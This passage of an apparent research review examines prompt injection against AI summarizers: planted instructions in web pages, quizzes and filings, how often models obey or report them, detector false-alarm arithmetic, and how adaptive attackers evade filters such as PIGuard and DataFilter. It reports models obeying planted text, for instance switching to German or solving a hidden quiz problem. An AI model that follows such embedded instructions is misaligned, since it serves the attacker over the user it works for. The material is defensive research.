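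Across all models, about 16% of runs mentioned the instruction, under 2% obeyed it and 13% failed for technical reasons. In the other 70% or so, the model apparently wrote a normal summary without mentioning the instruction. In some of those runs the model never saw it, because about half of the instructions in the full collection are in response headers, which a server sends along with the page and which only one of the four formats included. The reporting rate must therefore be higher than 16% among runs in which the model saw the instruction, but the paper does not give that figure.

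In six runs, the model warned about the instruction but obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German. The researchers had not asked the models to look for planted text, so the results show how often the models mention it unprompted. Asking them to report it might raise the rate considerably, but it might also produce false warnings. This test could not detect false warnings because every page contained a planted instruction.

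### Three demonstrations

Several people have run small tests of their own, which show that a behaviour can occur but include too few runs to estimate how often it does.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) used an algebra quiz with five printed problems as its test document. A second copy also had a sixth problem, which was in the extractable text but invisible on the page, and several odd requests to AI systems. Howard's team asked two assistants, Claude and Codex, for a complete answer sheet, running each once on each copy. Both solved the sixth problem when given the second copy. Claude explained that the problem was not on the printed page and that it had included it for completeness. Before solving it, Codex said that it treated notes addressed to AI as content rather than instructions.

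Both assistants ignored the odder requests, including one for a cryptographic signature. The sixth problem probably succeeded because it looked like part of the task. Someone who wants answers to a quiz might well want all of them, so the request did not clearly conflict with the user's, and the ranking rule does not cover such cases. The warning mattered more here than the obedience, because a teacher who read it could delete the extra answer.

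In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) planted six instructions aimed at AI systems in an imitation council page about rubbish collection. Text extraction removed two, and the other four reached Saxton's own multi-agent system, which read the page in three ways. Each time it gave the correct price and, as a summarizer should, listed the four instructions as untrusted text without carrying them out. But Saxton designed both the test and the system, and built the system with such attacks in mind, so an ordinary assistant might respond differently. Rather than rely on the model's judgement, Saxton also uses separate software to stop any agent that has read a web page from writing files or sending email.

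The lawyers' tests with hidden text in filings also had mixed results, so a lawyer can't assume that a filing is clean just because its summary has no warning. Techdirt's *Prompt injection stories* mentions these tests but doesn't give the number of models or runs.

### Instructions that belong in the document

Many legitimate documents consist largely of instructions, such as a manual's direction to disconnect the power or a court's order for a company to hand over records. A detector that removed every command would delete content that the summary has to include. CommandSans avoids this problem in part by looking only for instructions to AI systems.

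That distinction is getting less reliable because honest publishers now write for AI readers too. Saxton found a software vendor's documentation that included an instruction for any AI system reading it to fetch an index file first. Website owners also plant instructions to protect their content. Khodayari and colleagues counted about 4,000 of these, more than twice as many as those meant to influence a reputation. A warning that a page "contains instructions for AI" wouldn't distinguish between these uses. A more useful warning would describe the requested action and say whether a human visitor can see the instruction.

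Documents about planted instructions also cause false alarms. The keyword search by Khodayari and colleagues matched 27,860 passages in Common Crawl, but only 43% were real instructions. Others were in places such as tutorials, code examples and news articles, which showed the text to inform readers. A summarizer of legal news would face the same problem with any article that quotes the Connecticut filing.

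### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if planted instructions are rare. Suppose that 1 document in 1,000 contains one, and that a detector finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. Among 100,000 documents, 100 contain planted instructions and the detector finds 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

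d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the share of documents with planted instructions, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. To make half of the alarms correct in this example, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 clean documents.

A summary of several sources is more likely to include a false warning than a summary of one. If each clean source has a 1% chance of triggering a false warning and the errors are independent, about 10% of summaries of ten clean sources would contain at least one. Readers who see ten false warnings for every correct one will probably start to ignore all warnings.

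The true share of documents with planted instructions depends on the material. In Khodayari and colleagues' survey of the web, it was at least 1 in 124,000. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The share may be much higher where authors have a strong motive to plant instructions, as in conference submissions.

Test results can hide this problem. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web pages, defines precision as the share of flagged pages that contain an attack. Users care about this figure, but it depends on how many of the tested pages contain attacks. The detector in the example would have a precision of 99% on a test in which half of the pages contained attacks. Attacks were much rarer in Shaw's experiment, where a model that reviewed an assistant's actions made 367 decisions, only one of which concerned an attack. It blocked 6% of the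 legitimate actions and missed the attack.

Narrow rules produce fewer false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues' keyword search flagged only about 1 clean page in 112,000, so nearly half of the pages it flagged contained planted instructions, despite their rarity. But attackers can evade it by avoiding the familiar phrases. Combining two different checks can also reduce false alarms. If the detector in the example had to agree with a second one that was equally accurate and made independent errors, 90% of the alarms would be correct, and the pair would still find 90% of the attacks. The second check could compare the extracted text with the visible page. This comparison looks for hidden text rather than particular wording, so it would miss visible instructions.

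### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who can test a detector will usually find a way around it. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the existing detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo, but 26.7% of the attacks succeeded once another model had adapted them. For the filter DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.8% to 33.8%. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against their finished model, the attacker's success rate climbed throughout training, though more slowly when a second model checked the answers.

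An attacker doesn't need access to the victim's system, because they could develop the attack on a different model. In Gray Swan's competition, the attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

Attackers can instruct the model not to report the planted text, as participants in the competition in effect had to. They could also use reports to get someone else blamed. For example, a hotel owner could post a crude instruction in the comments on a rival's page, and a summarizer that flagged the whole page would warn travellers about the rival. A report should therefore identify the passage and, where possible, the account that posted it.

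### Reports about planted claims

None of these detectors addresses a planted claim such as "the park is open", because it contains no instruction. The attacker who disguised an order as a compliance rule had already made the order look more like a claim. Filters that look for unnatural wording don't help either, since the planted comments in WARP were more fluent than honest ones.

When a summarizer reports on a claim, it has to rely on where the claim came from or on what is missing. It could write that only one forum comment recommends a roadside assistance company, or that both pages describing the park as open sell tickets for a concert there. These statements don't accuse anyone, so they are accurate even if the commenter was a satisfied customer. Claude's cautious answer about the Ukrainian village in GDI's audit is a real example.

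Many true and useful details, such as a fault that only one customer noticed, come from a single source. If a summary flagged every single-source claim, a planted one would not stand out. The summarizer would have to flag only those that could harm the reader's finances or health. It also needs information that many systems discard, such as each page's address and each passage's author.

### An experiment on reporting

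An experiment on reporting would give a summarizer many sets of about ten sources, each set in five versions: unaltered, with a legitimate instruction such as an extract from a manual, with a visible planted instruction, with a hidden one, and with a planted claim. The researchers would save the exact text that reached the model, so that they could count results only over runs in which the model received the planted text. People who didn't know which version each summary came from would judge separately whether it had moved in the attacker's direction, compared with summaries of the unaltered sources, and whether it warned the reader, naming the right source and describing the planted text correctly.

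The unaltered sets matter as much as the attacks, and the experiment would need many of them. Even if a summarizer gave no false warnings on 3,000 unaltered sets, researchers could conclude only that its false-warning rate was probably below 0.1%. They should also compare several designs, including an ordinary model, a model asked to report planted instructions, a model trained to report them, and a filter like CommandSans that lists what it has removed. An adaptive attacker should try both to suppress warnings and to trigger false ones. A final stage would test whether the warnings change what readers believe or buy.

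Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Khodayari and colleagues come closest. They scored thousands of summaries separately for obeying planted instructions and for reporting them, but they used one page at a time and included no clean pages or planted claims. Shaw looked for disclosure only after an attack had worked, as did Dziemian and colleagues.

Existing methods would be enough to train a model to report planted instructions. Researchers who plant the text know its exact wording, so a program could check whether a warning quotes it, much as Guo and colleagues' programs check for a forbidden word. Xin and colleagues could add a sentence about the planted text to each preferred review. The training data would also need many clean documents and legitimate instructions, or the model could earn its reward by warning about everything.
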